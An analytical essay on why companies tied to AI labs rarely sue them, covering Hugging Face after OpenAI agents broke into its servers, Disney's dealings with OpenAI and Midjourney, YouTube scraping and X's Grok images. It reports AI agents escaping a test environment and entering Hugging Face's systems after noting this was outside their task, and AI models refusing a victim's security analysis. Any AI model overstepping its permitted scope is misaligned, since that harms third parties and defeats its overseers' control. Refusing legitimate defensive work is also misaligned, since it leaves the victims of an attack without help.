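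The hack helped Nvidia make its case for open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safety rules could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff used an open Chinese model instead. The day after Delangue published his demands, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that argues defenders need open models they can run themselves. Its 37 members included Hugging Face, a founding member, but not OpenAI.

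A shareholder trying to protect OpenAI from embarrassment would probably not have started such a group that week. But Nvidia might still not support a lawsuit, since the alliance lets it benefit commercially from OpenAI's failure without asking a court to make OpenAI pay damages.

### The claim Hugging Face could bring

The most obvious basis for a lawsuit is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is mainly a criminal law, but in a case like this one a victim that lost at least $5,000 within a year can sue for compensation and an injunction. The cost of investigating a break-in and restoring systems counts as a loss, so Hugging Face should have little trouble reaching $5,000.

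Hugging Face might have more trouble recovering a large sum. A victim that qualifies through the $5,000 rule can claim only economic losses, and the Act does not provide the fixed damages per work that make copyright cases so expensive for labs. Hugging Face has not published its costs, which may be far below $100 million. A claim for lost business would be hard to argue because investors were willing to pay more for the company after the hack than before it.

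California's equivalent, section 502 of the state's Penal Code, is more favourable to victims. They don't have to show a minimum loss to sue. A court can order a losing defendant to pay the victim's legal fees, and can award punitive damages if the defendant acted wilfully and with malice, fraud or oppression.

The harder problem under both laws is proving OpenAI's state of mind. The federal provisions that fit a break-in generally require intentional access to a computer, and the California ones require that the defendant acted knowingly. OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, that it had tried to confine them, and that their task was to attack a test program.

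In reply, Hugging Face could point out that OpenAI deliberately told its agents to hack something and weakened their safeguards for that purpose. One OpenAI team had already seen agents getting online without permission. Some agents also noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and continued anyway. But a court would have to decide whether what an AI agent "knew" counts as the knowledge of the company running it, and there is little law on that.

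The closest precedent may be *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 appeal about a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and disabled far more computers than he expected. The court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access the computers, but not that he meant to harm them. If Hugging Face could show that OpenAI intended the access, this ruling would help it even though OpenAI never wanted the damage. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried, however poorly, to keep its agents out of them.

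Hugging Face could also sue for negligence, which requires only a lack of reasonable care. OpenAI's admissions about missed warnings and missing monitoring would help its case. But US courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and the federal anti-hacking statute expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software.

The claim looks respectable but far from certain to succeed, and worth much less to Hugging Face than to the public. A ruling on whether labs are liable for their agents' break-ins would affect every company that AI agents might attack. An injunction could also make some of OpenAI's promises binding. For example, OpenAI says it now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all tests where they can use tools, but it can change that policy at any time.

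### Who decides whether to sue

Hugging Face has two years to sue under the federal statute, counting from the act or from when it discovered the damage, and three years under California's. The deadlines fall around July 2028 and July 2029. If Nvidia completes the purchase in the first half of 2027, it will control Hugging Face for more than a year before the first deadline.

Buying a company does not normally cancel its legal claims. If Nvidia buys the shares, Hugging Face keeps the right to sue, and Nvidia can choose the directors who decide whether to use it. If Hugging Face merges into another company, that company inherits the claim. Only a sale of selected assets could exclude the claim, and a payment of $11.9 billion to shareholders suggests this is not an asset sale.

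Hugging Face's former shareholders generally could no longer sue on its behalf once they sold. An Nvidia shareholder could complain that the board was wasting a valuable claim, but US courts seldom overrule directors on such decisions. Nvidia could also make Hugging Face release the claim, perhaps as a small term in a larger contract with OpenAI.

Nvidia may already have some influence over the claim. Merger agreements often bar the company being sold from starting or settling major lawsuits without the buyer's consent. Competition law stops a buyer from running the other company before the deal closes, but it usually allows such terms. Hugging Face and Nvidia have not published their agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes one.

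The earlier formula suggests that Nvidia would have little reason to bring the case. Its stake in OpenAI is only about 3.5%, but even that matters when the damages are modest. If Nvidia had an even chance of winning $100 million and spent $10 million on legal fees, it would expect to lose money by suing if a victory cut OpenAI's value by more than about $2.2 billion, roughly a quarter of 1% of the lab's 2026 valuation. Nvidia's chip sales to OpenAI are probably an even bigger deterrent.

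### Why Hugging Face didn't sue

None of that explains the choice Hugging Face made in July. Almost five weeks before the sale became public, Delangue told CNN he didn't want to sue, so the purchase didn't change the company's position. Even earlier, on July 21, the statement in which OpenAI first accepted responsibility ended with a friendly message from Delangue thanking it for its collaboration.

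The dates are not conclusive. Nvidia and Hugging Face have not said when they began sale talks, and companies rarely agree on a $12.9 billion sale in a few days. Delangue told reporters that "this summer the planets aligned", which could include July. A founder hoping to sell to Nvidia had some reason to avoid a fight with one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

Yet he openly challenged OpenAI, which would be a strange way to protect Nvidia's investment in it. He publicly demanded $100 million, said on television that the attack was a crime, and published a report far more detailed than OpenAI's. In early August he was still criticising OpenAI, telling Fortune (2026) that constant checking of agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

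No other lab is known to have broken into Hugging Face on this scale, so the most useful comparison, whether Hugging Face sued another lab over the same conduct, isn't available. Other victims of the same agents aren't much use as comparisons either. The agents used the cloud company Modal as a base for the attack, but they got in through a customer's unsecured application, and Hugging Face later clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. Modal's claim would therefore be weaker than Hugging Face's even if it had no investors in common with OpenAI.

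Delangue's own explanation was the company's size, which is partly convincing. A lawsuit takes up senior staff's time, and a company of 200 people has few such staff to spare. Lack of money is a less convincing reason, because Hugging Face was worth at least $4.5 billion, and a company with a prominent claim against a rich defendant can often find lawyers who will work for a share of the winnings.

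Hugging Face's relationship with OpenAI is a better reason not to sue. OpenAI was a customer and has published open models on the site. Hugging Face depends on labs uploading their work, and suing one might make others more cautious about doing so. Under the formula, this is a business tie, and it would have existed even if Nvidia had never bought shares in either company.

Discovery would have been uncomfortable for Hugging Face too. OpenAI's lawyers could have demanded records of how Hugging Face protected its servers and what it knew about its security weaknesses. Customers whose private data the agents reached might then have used those records against the company.

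These reasons, together with the uncertain law and the modest damages, are enough to explain why Hugging Face didn't sue, even if Nvidia had no influence on the decision. The investors it shared with OpenAI may have reinforced the decision, but there is no public evidence that any of them asked for it. Nvidia's purchase is more likely to affect whether Hugging Face sues in the future. If new evidence made the claim much stronger in 2027, or OpenAI's agents broke in again, an independent Hugging Face could reconsider its decision. As a subsidiary, it would need approval from Nvidia, which owns part of OpenAI and sells it chips.

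### What Nvidia could do instead

Once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, it might protect the site better than a court would. Nvidia supplies chips that OpenAI needs, so OpenAI's managers would probably respond to it faster than to a 200-person start-up. It could ask for better containment of agents, early warning of risky tests, or the records that Delangue wanted.

OpenAI has already made some large changes without a lawsuit from Hugging Face or any visible pressure from Nvidia. OpenAI, which called the hack a "warning shot", reported in August that it had paused part of its training to improve security and that its largest planned run of one kind of training remained on hold. These measures should also protect other companies, because agents that can't get out of a test environment can't attack anybody. They followed Hugging Face's public disclosure, heavy press coverage and OpenAI's own alarm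 at what it had found, so it is hard to say how much a lawsuit would have added.

Some of what Hugging Face received was narrower, such as access to OpenAI's security tools, which helps it defend its own servers but does little for the next target. Nvidia might be content with more help of this kind. In the September announcement, Huang offered Nvidia's help with the platform's reliability and safety but did not mention the hack or ask anything of OpenAI.

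## Disney, which sued some AI companies and agreed to invest in another

Disney sued two AI companies in 2025 and sent warning letters to others. That December it agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the investment fell through about three months later. Unlike Hugging Face, Disney has a large legal department and claims of a kind familiar to courts. Its tie to OpenAI also had a clear beginning and end, so this case is the closest available to a before-and-after test of whether a stake keeps a company from suing.

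### Two years without a lawsuit

The film studios were late to sue. A group of artists sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator, in January 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI that December, and the big record companies sued two AI music services in June 2024. The studios had still not sued by then, although image generators readily produced images of their characters.

In November 2024, The Atlantic reported that Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and others had trained AI on a collection of subtitles from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. In December, the Writers Guild of America, the union for US screenwriters, responded with a public letter to the heads of the major studios. The guild urged them to take "immediate legal action" against any company that had trained AI on guild members' work, and complained that the studios had done nothing to stop the theft.

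The Guild couldn't sue in the studios' place, because a studio normally owns the copyright in a script it commissions. The Guild argued that its contract with the studios obliged them to defend those copyrights.

Disney had no known stake in a lab at the time, so a stake can't explain why it waited. More plausible reasons are that the law was unsettled, other plaintiffs were already paying to test it, and the studios wanted to use AI themselves, one of the main issues in the 2023 writers' strike. Amazon did own part of a lab, and its studio stayed out of the later suits. But until June 2025 the studio behaved no differently from its competitors, so their conduct in those two years didn't show which of them had a stake in a lab.

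### Six companies and how Disney treated them

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on June 11, 2025, the first time that major Hollywood studios had sued an AI company, according to Georgetown Law. Aird & Berlis' *Hollywood vs. AI* reports that the studios had first sent warnings, which they say Midjourney ignored. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit on September 4, and the court later combined the two cases.

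| Company | Alleged copying | What Disney did | Business tie to Disney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Trained on the studios' films and shows, and draws their characters for subscribers | Warnings, then a suit on June 11, 2025 | None known |
| MiniMax (China) | Its Hailuo video generator produces the characters and used them in advertising | Suit with Universal and Warner, September 16, 2025 | None known |
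| Character.AI | Chatbots that posed as Disney characters | Warning letter, September 2025 | None known |
| Google | Its image and video models copy characters on a large scale | Warning letter, December 10, 2025 | YouTube's television service carries Disney's channels |
| OpenAI | Sora 2 users made videos of studio characters | Opted out in autumn 2025, then agreed a licence and investment on December 11 | Planned stake, licence and software contract, abandoned in March 2026 |
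| ByteDance (China) | Its Seedance 2.0 video generator produces the characters | Warning letter, February 13, 2026 | Disney promotes its films on TikTok, which ByteDance created |

When OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, Disney had sued only two AI companies, Midjourney and MiniMax. It had not sued Google, ByteDance or Character.AI, though it had no plan to buy shares in them. The lack of a lawsuit against OpenAI therefore looks much less unusual than it would if Disney had sued everyone else.

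Neither defendant had a deal with Disney. Midjourney had also ignored warnings, and MiniMax had marketed its product as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quoted a lawyer named Williams, who said that other services could produce the same superheroes but "aren't tweeting out advertisements about being able to do it". Both defendants were far smaller than Google or ByteDance, so they were less able to keep a case going for years.

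Character.AI, by contrast, quickly removed the Disney chatbots after one letter. Disney's lawyers had complained about copyright and also cited reports that some of the service's chatbots were sexually exploiting children. The removal covered only characters that Disney owned, so a chatbot with an invented name could keep operating.

### What Disney wanted from OpenAI before the deal

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. Shortly before the launch, it told studios and talent agencies that copyrighted characters could appear in users' videos unless the owners opted out. Disney opted out, Reuters reported, but within days the app was full of other companies' characters.

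On October 6, the Motion Picture Association, a trade body to which Disney belongs, said that videos infringing its members' films had spread since the launch and that preventing this was OpenAI's responsibility, not the owners'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already begun to retreat on October 3, when he promised to give owners more detailed control over their characters, closer to an opt-in system, and suggested sharing revenue with those who opted in.

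So OpenAI made the concession about ten weeks before Disney agreed to buy any shares. The concession also covered every owner of characters, including companies too small to threaten OpenAI.

### The December agreement

The Walt Disney Company announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. Under the agreement, users of Sora and ChatGPT's image generator could create videos and images with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars for three years. Disney would show a selection of the videos on Disney+, build products with OpenAI's models and give ChatGPT to its employees.

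Disney was thus going to be OpenAI's shareholder, licensor and customer. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI* reports that Disney committed to being a "major customer" for only one year and that OpenAI would pay an undisclosed rate for the characters. Iger, then Disney's chief executive, gave a commercial reason for the deal: "We’d rather participate than be disrupted by it" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Bob Iger says Disney’s $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an ‘opportunity’*).

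The licence gave Disney considerable control over how people used its characters. It excluded actors' faces and voices. Users could not put the characters in scenes with sex, drugs, alcohol or other companies' characters.

Press reports said that OpenAI could not train its models on Disney's material. That protected Disney from future training, but a model that could already produce a convincing Darth Vader had presumably been trained on pictures of him. The announcement did not mention past training or whether Disney would release OpenAI from claims over it, though a final contract might well have included such a release.

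Disney sent its warning letter to Google the day before it announced the OpenAI agreement. Iger told CNBC that Disney had raised its concerns with Google for some time without success, which may fully explain the letter. But Disney also had a new reason to act against Google that week, because its licence to OpenAI was exclusive for part of its term, and an exclusive licence is worth more if competitors can't offer the same characters for free. A stake in one lab could make a company more eager to sue that lab's rivals. The earlier formula omits this effect because it considers only one defendant.

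### The deal that never closed

In February 2026, Disney was still planning to put Sora videos on Disney+, according to The Walt Disney Company's *Q1 FY26 Earnings Transcript*. On March 24, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Disney's staff learned of the decision 30 minutes after the two companies met, according to a Reuters report relayed in Disney Tourist Blog's *Disney’s Groundbreaking AI Deal Is Dead*. Reuters' source called it "a big rug-pull".

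Altman gave a more favorable account in an interview covered by TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. He said he had warned both Iger and his successor, Josh D'Amaro, before the decision. Both accounts could be true if the chief executives knew and the people working on the project did not.

Two people familiar with Disney's agreement to invest in OpenAI told Reuters that it had never closed and that no money had changed hands. When announced in December, the deal was still subject to final contracts and board approval. In Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, Traube, a lawyer, said the companies had probably never settled the final terms. In August, Disney's finance chief referred to cash the company had once set aside for OpenAI, according to The Walt Disney Company's *Q3 FY26 Earnings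 Transcript* (2026). The warrants were part of the same unfinished deal, so Disney almost certainly never owned any part of OpenAI.

Disney is an odd test case. For about three months it expected to become an OpenAI shareholder and had told its own investors so, which would have made suing OpenAI embarrassing. That gave Disney a real reason for restraint, but the reason came from a prospective business relationship that OpenAI could end by closing one product.

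### Did Disney's stance change afterwards?

There is no public sign that Disney has sued OpenAI since leaving the deal, or sent it a warning letter like the one it sent Google. In its statement on leaving, printed in Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End* (2026), Disney said it respected OpenAI's decision and appreciated the "constructive collaboration". It promised to keep working with AI platforms that respected intellectual property. In April, Altman said the companies were still discussing other ways to work together.

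If the planned stake had been keeping Disney from suing, Disney should have become more likely to sue once the investment fell through. It also had a new grievance, because it had lost a project it had promoted to shareholders. Disney still has not sued, which counts against the ownership explanation.

It doesn't count heavily, though, because other things changed too. Closing Sora removed the app that had provoked the complaints, although OpenAI's image generator remained. Disney had a new chief executive, and because talks were continuing, it might still have had business to lose. Disney may still sue. US copyright law gives an owner three years to do so, which gives Disney until about September 2028 for the first Sora 2 videos. Any release of legal claims in the final contract would presumably have ended with the deal.

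### Midjourney turns the studios' own AI against them

Opponents in court may use a company's investment in AI against it. Midjourney's main defence is fair use, and it has tried to show that the studios do much the same thing it does. It asked for documents about how the studios develop and use AI image and video tools, and their policies on these tools. It also asked for every prompt the studios' lawyers had typed into Midjourney while preparing the complaints.

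A. Joel Richlin, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused most of Midjourney's requests for evidence from the studios on June 15, 2026. Midjourney had argued that if the studios built similar models, they conceded that such models create something new. Richlin answered that fair use depends on what the defendant did with the copied work. He relied partly on a 2024 ruling in the New York Times' case that judges need not consider whether a copyright owner does business with other AI companies. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) gives the fullest account of Richlin's decision.

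Midjourney's other argument was "unclean hands", a rule that can deny a remedy to a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. Courts rarely apply it, and a defendant must show that it was personally injured by the plaintiff's conduct. Richlin did not think general evidence about the studios' AI use would show such an injury.

The unused prompts were also off limits because they would reveal how the studios' lawyers had planned the case. Tushnet was uneasy about this part. If it matters how hard someone must try to get a forbidden image from a model, the failed attempts are useful evidence.

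But Richlin did require the studios to produce documents sufficient to show when they had approved AI images or videos that were meant for consumers and featured the characters in the lawsuit. They also had to disclose any AI they had trained, or considered training, for that purpose. They did not have to disclose AI they used only internally. He allowed the consumer material because it bears on market harm, which is part of the fair use test.

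Disney's agreement with OpenAI seems to fit that category, since it would have let the public make videos of Yoda and Iron Man. The agreement could help or hurt Disney's case against Midjourney. A licence for 200 characters is good evidence that AI companies will pay for what Midjourney used without paying. But the private terms might make a worse impression on a jury, especially if OpenAI was paying little for the characters while Disney invested $1 billion.

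Midjourney asked the district judge, John Kronstadt, to overturn parts of the ruling. In its filing, it accused the studios of copying millions of images without a licence themselves (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called the request a "fishing expedition" and said that the studios didn't want to stop AI or even close Midjourney (Videomaker, *Midjourney says studios train their own AI on copyrighted work*). At a hearing on August 17, Kronstadt questioned the limits on disclosure and suggested that the studios' own use of copyrighted work might be relevant to licensing markets (Daily Journal, 2026, *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case*).

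For a company deciding whether to sue, this drawback grows with its involvement in AI. Disney would have faced it even if it owned no shares in any lab, because the ruling depends on how a studio uses AI.

The same case shows how much a studio can obtain through discovery. The court had ordered the parties to finish mediation by August 19, according to McKool Smith, but the case was still going in the autumn. On September 29, Richlin approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to hand over a complete copy of the images and videos it used to train its video model and five generations of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) explains that a named person must swear that nothing is missing, and that the studios' lawyers can question that person under oath.

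Only those lawyers and their experts will see the data, at least for now. Even so, a licence like the December agreement would not give outsiders a comparable check on how OpenAI trained Sora.

Midjourney may still narrow the case. In July it asked Kronstadt to dismiss the claim that it is responsible for what its subscribers create, citing a Supreme Court decision from March that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against companies that deliberately promote infringement, Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. The motion was still pending in October, according to PayAuthors.

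### Did OpenAI buy silence, or did Disney win control?

On one reading, OpenAI offered Disney shares and a partnership to keep its most dangerous potential plaintiff from suing. Disney had good lawyers, famous characters and an app full of public evidence. It was suing a small image company over outputs that OpenAI's products could also generate. The partnership would have made a test case between Disney and OpenAI very unlikely, and might have ended Disney's claim over past training.

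The other reading is that Disney used the threat of a lawsuit to get what it would otherwise have sued for. *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025) quoted Matthew Sag, a law professor, as saying that AI companies must either filter out characters like Disney's or license them. Axios' *Disney's landmark OpenAI deal comes as AI battle rages* likewise described lawsuits and warning letters as pressure on AI companies to make deals before courts made them pay more. Three months before Disney's deal with OpenAI, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors and publishers at least $1.5 billion.

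The second reading fits the dates better. OpenAI began making concessions in October, when, as far as anyone knows, no stake was on offer. Disney also went no further than warnings with Google and ByteDance, and it did not act against OpenAI after their deal fell through.

The planned shares were also small. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion in a share sale that October, so $1 billion would have bought roughly 0.2%. A stake of that size hardly mattered in the earlier example because the assumed damages were $1 billion. But the complaint against Midjourney lists only about 150 works, which would limit statutory damages to $22.5 million. Suppose Disney had an even chance of winning that much from OpenAI and spent $5 million on lawyers. With a 0.2% stake, it would expect to lose money by suing if a ruling in its favor took more than about $6.2 billion off OpenAI's value, and a drop of that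 size, a little over 1%, is quite possible.

But a company with annual revenue of about $94 billion sues to control for decades who may use its characters and what they pay, not to make a few million dollars. If that control made a victory worth even $1 billion to Disney, the shares would again be too small to affect the decision. The licence was a much better reason not to sue, because it offered Disney that control directly.

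The agreement could still harm other people. OpenAI's October concession helped every owner of characters, but the December terms helped only Disney. The Writers Guild, which a year earlier had asked the studios to sue, told its members that the deal with OpenAI "appears to sanction its theft of our work". Disney could license the characters without the consent of most of the people who wrote them, and if it chose never to sue over how OpenAI had trained its models, those writers could not bring a claim of their own.

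## YouTube and X, platforms with the same owner as a lab

YouTube and X each share an owner with an AI lab, so they can't cut ties with it the way Disney and OpenAI, as separate companies, could with each other. Google owns YouTube and builds the Gemini models. SpaceX owns both X and the lab, called xAI for most of its history, that makes the Grok chatbot. Each platform writes rules to protect the people who post on it, and can enforce them by blocking software, suspending accounts or going to court. If the parent company's own lab breaks those rules, the same executives are responsible for both the rules and the violation.

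In the earlier formula, complete ownership means that *s* equals 1, and the value of suing becomes

*pD* − *c* − *p*(*D* + *L*) − *B* = −*c* − *pL* − *B*

The damages cancel out because the parent would be paying itself, and everything left is a cost. Suing never pays, however serious the harm.

A platform can still sue labs that its parent company doesn't own. YouTube had good grounds to complain about OpenAI but didn't, and the best public explanation for this doesn't involve share ownership.

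### A million hours of YouTube

By late 2021, OpenAI was running short of good English text for training, according to an April 2024 New York Times investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. OpenAI built a speech recognition tool called Whisper, and a team that included its president, Greg Brockman, transcribed more than one million hours of YouTube videos. OpenAI then used the transcripts to train GPT-4. Some employees had discussed whether this might break YouTube's rules.

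YouTube forbids using its videos in applications that are "independent" of the platform. Its terms also forbid automated downloading without permission.

Two people told the Times that some Google employees had known about OpenAI's copying. They said Google did not intervene because it had also trained AI on transcripts of YouTube videos, possibly infringing the creators' copyrights, and a complaint about OpenAI could have led to an outcry about Google.

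A Google spokesman said the company did not know about OpenAI's practices. He added that Google prohibits unauthorised scraping (copying a site's content with software) and acts against it when there is a clear legal or technical basis. Google also said its agreements with creators allowed it to train on some YouTube content.

The claim about Google's motive therefore rests on two unnamed people, and Google disputes it. But Google confirmed to CNBC in June 2025 that it trains AI models on part of YouTube's library.

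### Fear of exposure is not the same as protecting a stake

Google had no known stake in OpenAI, which was becoming one of its most dangerous competitors. If the Times's sources were right, Google was afraid of what a dispute would reveal about its own conduct. That is a separate cost of suing, which we can call *E*:

*pD* − *c* − *ps*(*D* + *L*) − *B* − *E* > 0

*E* could be large for Google even if *s* were zero. In discovery, OpenAI's lawyers could have asked how Google had used the same videos. A judge might have defined the creators' rights in a way that also limited Google. Creators who learned about Google's training from the news coverage might have sued Google.

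If Google were protecting its investments, it would sue OpenAI and spare Anthropic, in which it owns a large stake. If it were worried about exposure, it would leave both alone. In July 2024, the news site Proof News reported that Anthropic, Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce had used a dataset containing subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos. There is no public sign that Google has sued any of them, or OpenAI, over training on YouTube. Since Google spared companies whether or not it owned part of them, exposure is the better explanation.

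But weak legal claims could explain the same pattern. Creators usually keep the copyright in their videos, so Google has no standing to sue for infringement. It could sue over its terms of service, but X made a similar claim against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, and lost in May 2024. William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that X could not use contract law to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it would give Google's lawyers a reason to be cautious.

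Google has also gained a business reason to stay quiet since then, because OpenAI began renting computers from Google's cloud in 2025. That may help explain why Google stayed quiet after its own training became public and it had less to hide, but it can't explain Google's silence in 2022 or 2023.

### What Google has done about scraping since

In December 2024, YouTube added a setting that lets creators allow outside companies to train on their videos. It is off by default, and creators can approve particular companies from a list that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The setting doesn't apply to Google's own training.

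Google also sued over scraping in December 2025, though the case concerned its search results rather than YouTube. The defendant was SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results and sells them, and Google accused it of getting around a protective system called SearchGuard. The Information had reported that August that OpenAI was using search results from SerpApi, but Google did not sue OpenAI. Because the case is about a company that resells search results, Google can also avoid arguing about whether AI developers may train on other people's work.

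The SerpApi case relies on section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans breaking through technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. Anyone injured by the breach can sue, even without owning the copyright. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act.

Google could try the same claim over YouTube. If the videos that OpenAI transcribed averaged ten minutes, a million hours would be six million videos. If a court treated each one as a separate breach, the minimum award would be $1.2 billion, so even a one-in-ten chance of winning would be worth $120 million before legal fees. Google would first have to prove that OpenAI had broken a technical protection, and the Times did not report that it had. Google would also have to sue within three years, and proof that its staff knew about the copying early could mean that the deadline has already passed.

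In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google uses YouTube videos for AI without paying creators or letting them refuse, while its rules bar rival developers from using the same videos.

### Creators sue the companies that YouTube left alone

YouTube creators generally own their work and can sue for themselves, unlike the screenwriters who wanted Disney to sue. One creator sued OpenAI over the transcripts in August 2024, and others have since sued several companies that train video generators.

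The newer lawsuits use section 1201, which works well for small creators. They can claim its fixed damages even if they never registered their videos with the US Copyright Office, and few YouTubers do. The argument that training is fair use is also less of a threat to them, because courts have often treated breaking a digital lock as a separate violation from copying the work it protects.

So far, judges have mostly let these cases continue. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported in August that Snap must face creators' claims. In October, a California judge refused to dismiss a case over millions of videos that creators say ByteDance scraped, finding it plausible that ByteDance had got around at least some of YouTube's protections (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). Apple lost a similar argument days later (MediaPost, *Apple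 Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). A New York judge has since ruled that Runway, which makes AI video tools, must face a scraping suit (Law360, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so none of these companies has yet lost a case.

Google invested in Runway in 2023 and has no known stake in ByteDance or Apple. It has pursued none of the three over YouTube, leaving that to the creators. This is more evidence that Google doesn't choose whom to pursue over YouTube based on its shareholdings.

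Amazon's defence suggests that creators are at a disadvantage when they sue without Google. Three creators accuse Amazon of scraping millions of videos to train Nova Reel, its video model. Amazon answered that they had not linked it to particular datasets and that their claims were "entirely speculative", according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. YouTube's server records might show who downloaded which videos. Google could check those records before deciding whether to sue, while the creators would have to wait until discovery, if their case gets that far, to ask a court to order Google to hand them over.

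### How X, xAI and SpaceX came under one owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and founded xAI the following year. xAI used X's posts, X sold access to xAI's Grok through its subscriptions, and Musk said in November 2023 that X's investors would own 25% of xAI.

On March 28, 2025, xAI bought X with shares in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. SpaceX then bought the combined company on February 2, 2026, for about $250 billion in shares. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the xAI companies have since taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.

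Before the first merger, an investor in X could have complained that an xAI product was damaging X. Musk controlled both companies, so the complaint might have achieved little, but X's directors owed duties to X's shareholders. After the merger, the two companies had the same shareholders.

X also began to treat outside developers much as YouTube does. In June 2025 it barred them from using its posts to train large AI models, while its own lab kept access.

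### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X added Grok's image editor to its social network. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a written request, and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly. Many users asked it to undress real women and children or put them in sexual poses.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, about 41% of the 4.4 million images it posted in that time. Grok had made only about 300,000 images in the nine days before. The surge began on New Year's Eve, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

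The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated a higher total. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days and used AI to help classify them. CCDH classified 12,995 of these, or 65%, as sexualised, as shown in the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Extrapolating to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised ones, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

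The sample is so large that the sampling error on the 3 million figure is only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on roughly 100 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. How the CCDH classified the images matters more than sampling error. It counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and it did not look at the prompts, so the total mixes altered photos of real people with invented images. The Times counted only women and covered a shorter period, which accounts for much of the gap between the two estimates.

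Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The CCDH's sample doesn't quite support that, since 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images might not meet the legal definition. Even a small fraction of that number would be a very serious failure.

### Regulators found that the law still saw two companies

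Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act applies to images that users share with each other, but generally not to images a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading the images, but not the separate Grok service for creating them, even though the two had been one business for almost a year.

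The UK's data protection regulator opened an investigation on February 3 into both how X and xAI developed Grok and how they deployed it. Ofcom's researchers also planned to test X and Grok from their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Ofcom narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving the user's age. This fault was not directly related to the Grok images, and X fixed it as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no finding yet on the Grok images. If X broke the law, Ofcom could fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

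The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 and had not reached a decision by December 3. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large platforms, requires X to assess the risks its service creates. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer leave its owner's AI out of a risk report by treating it as a separate service.

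In the United States, the pressure came mainly from state governments. In mid-January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop and gave it five days to confirm what steps it was taking (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). Later that month, at least 30 attorneys general from states and territories signed a joint letter asking xAI to stop Grok from producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their posts (D.C. Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*).

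Minnesota then banned services that make non-consensual sexual images from August 1, with fines of up to $500,000 for each breach. xAI failed to persuade a court to block the law, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reported in September. An EU ban on such tools took effect in the first week of December.

Baltimore was among the first public bodies to sue. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in March, seeks penalties and an injunction against X, xAI and SpaceX under the city's consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. Both states say the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice.

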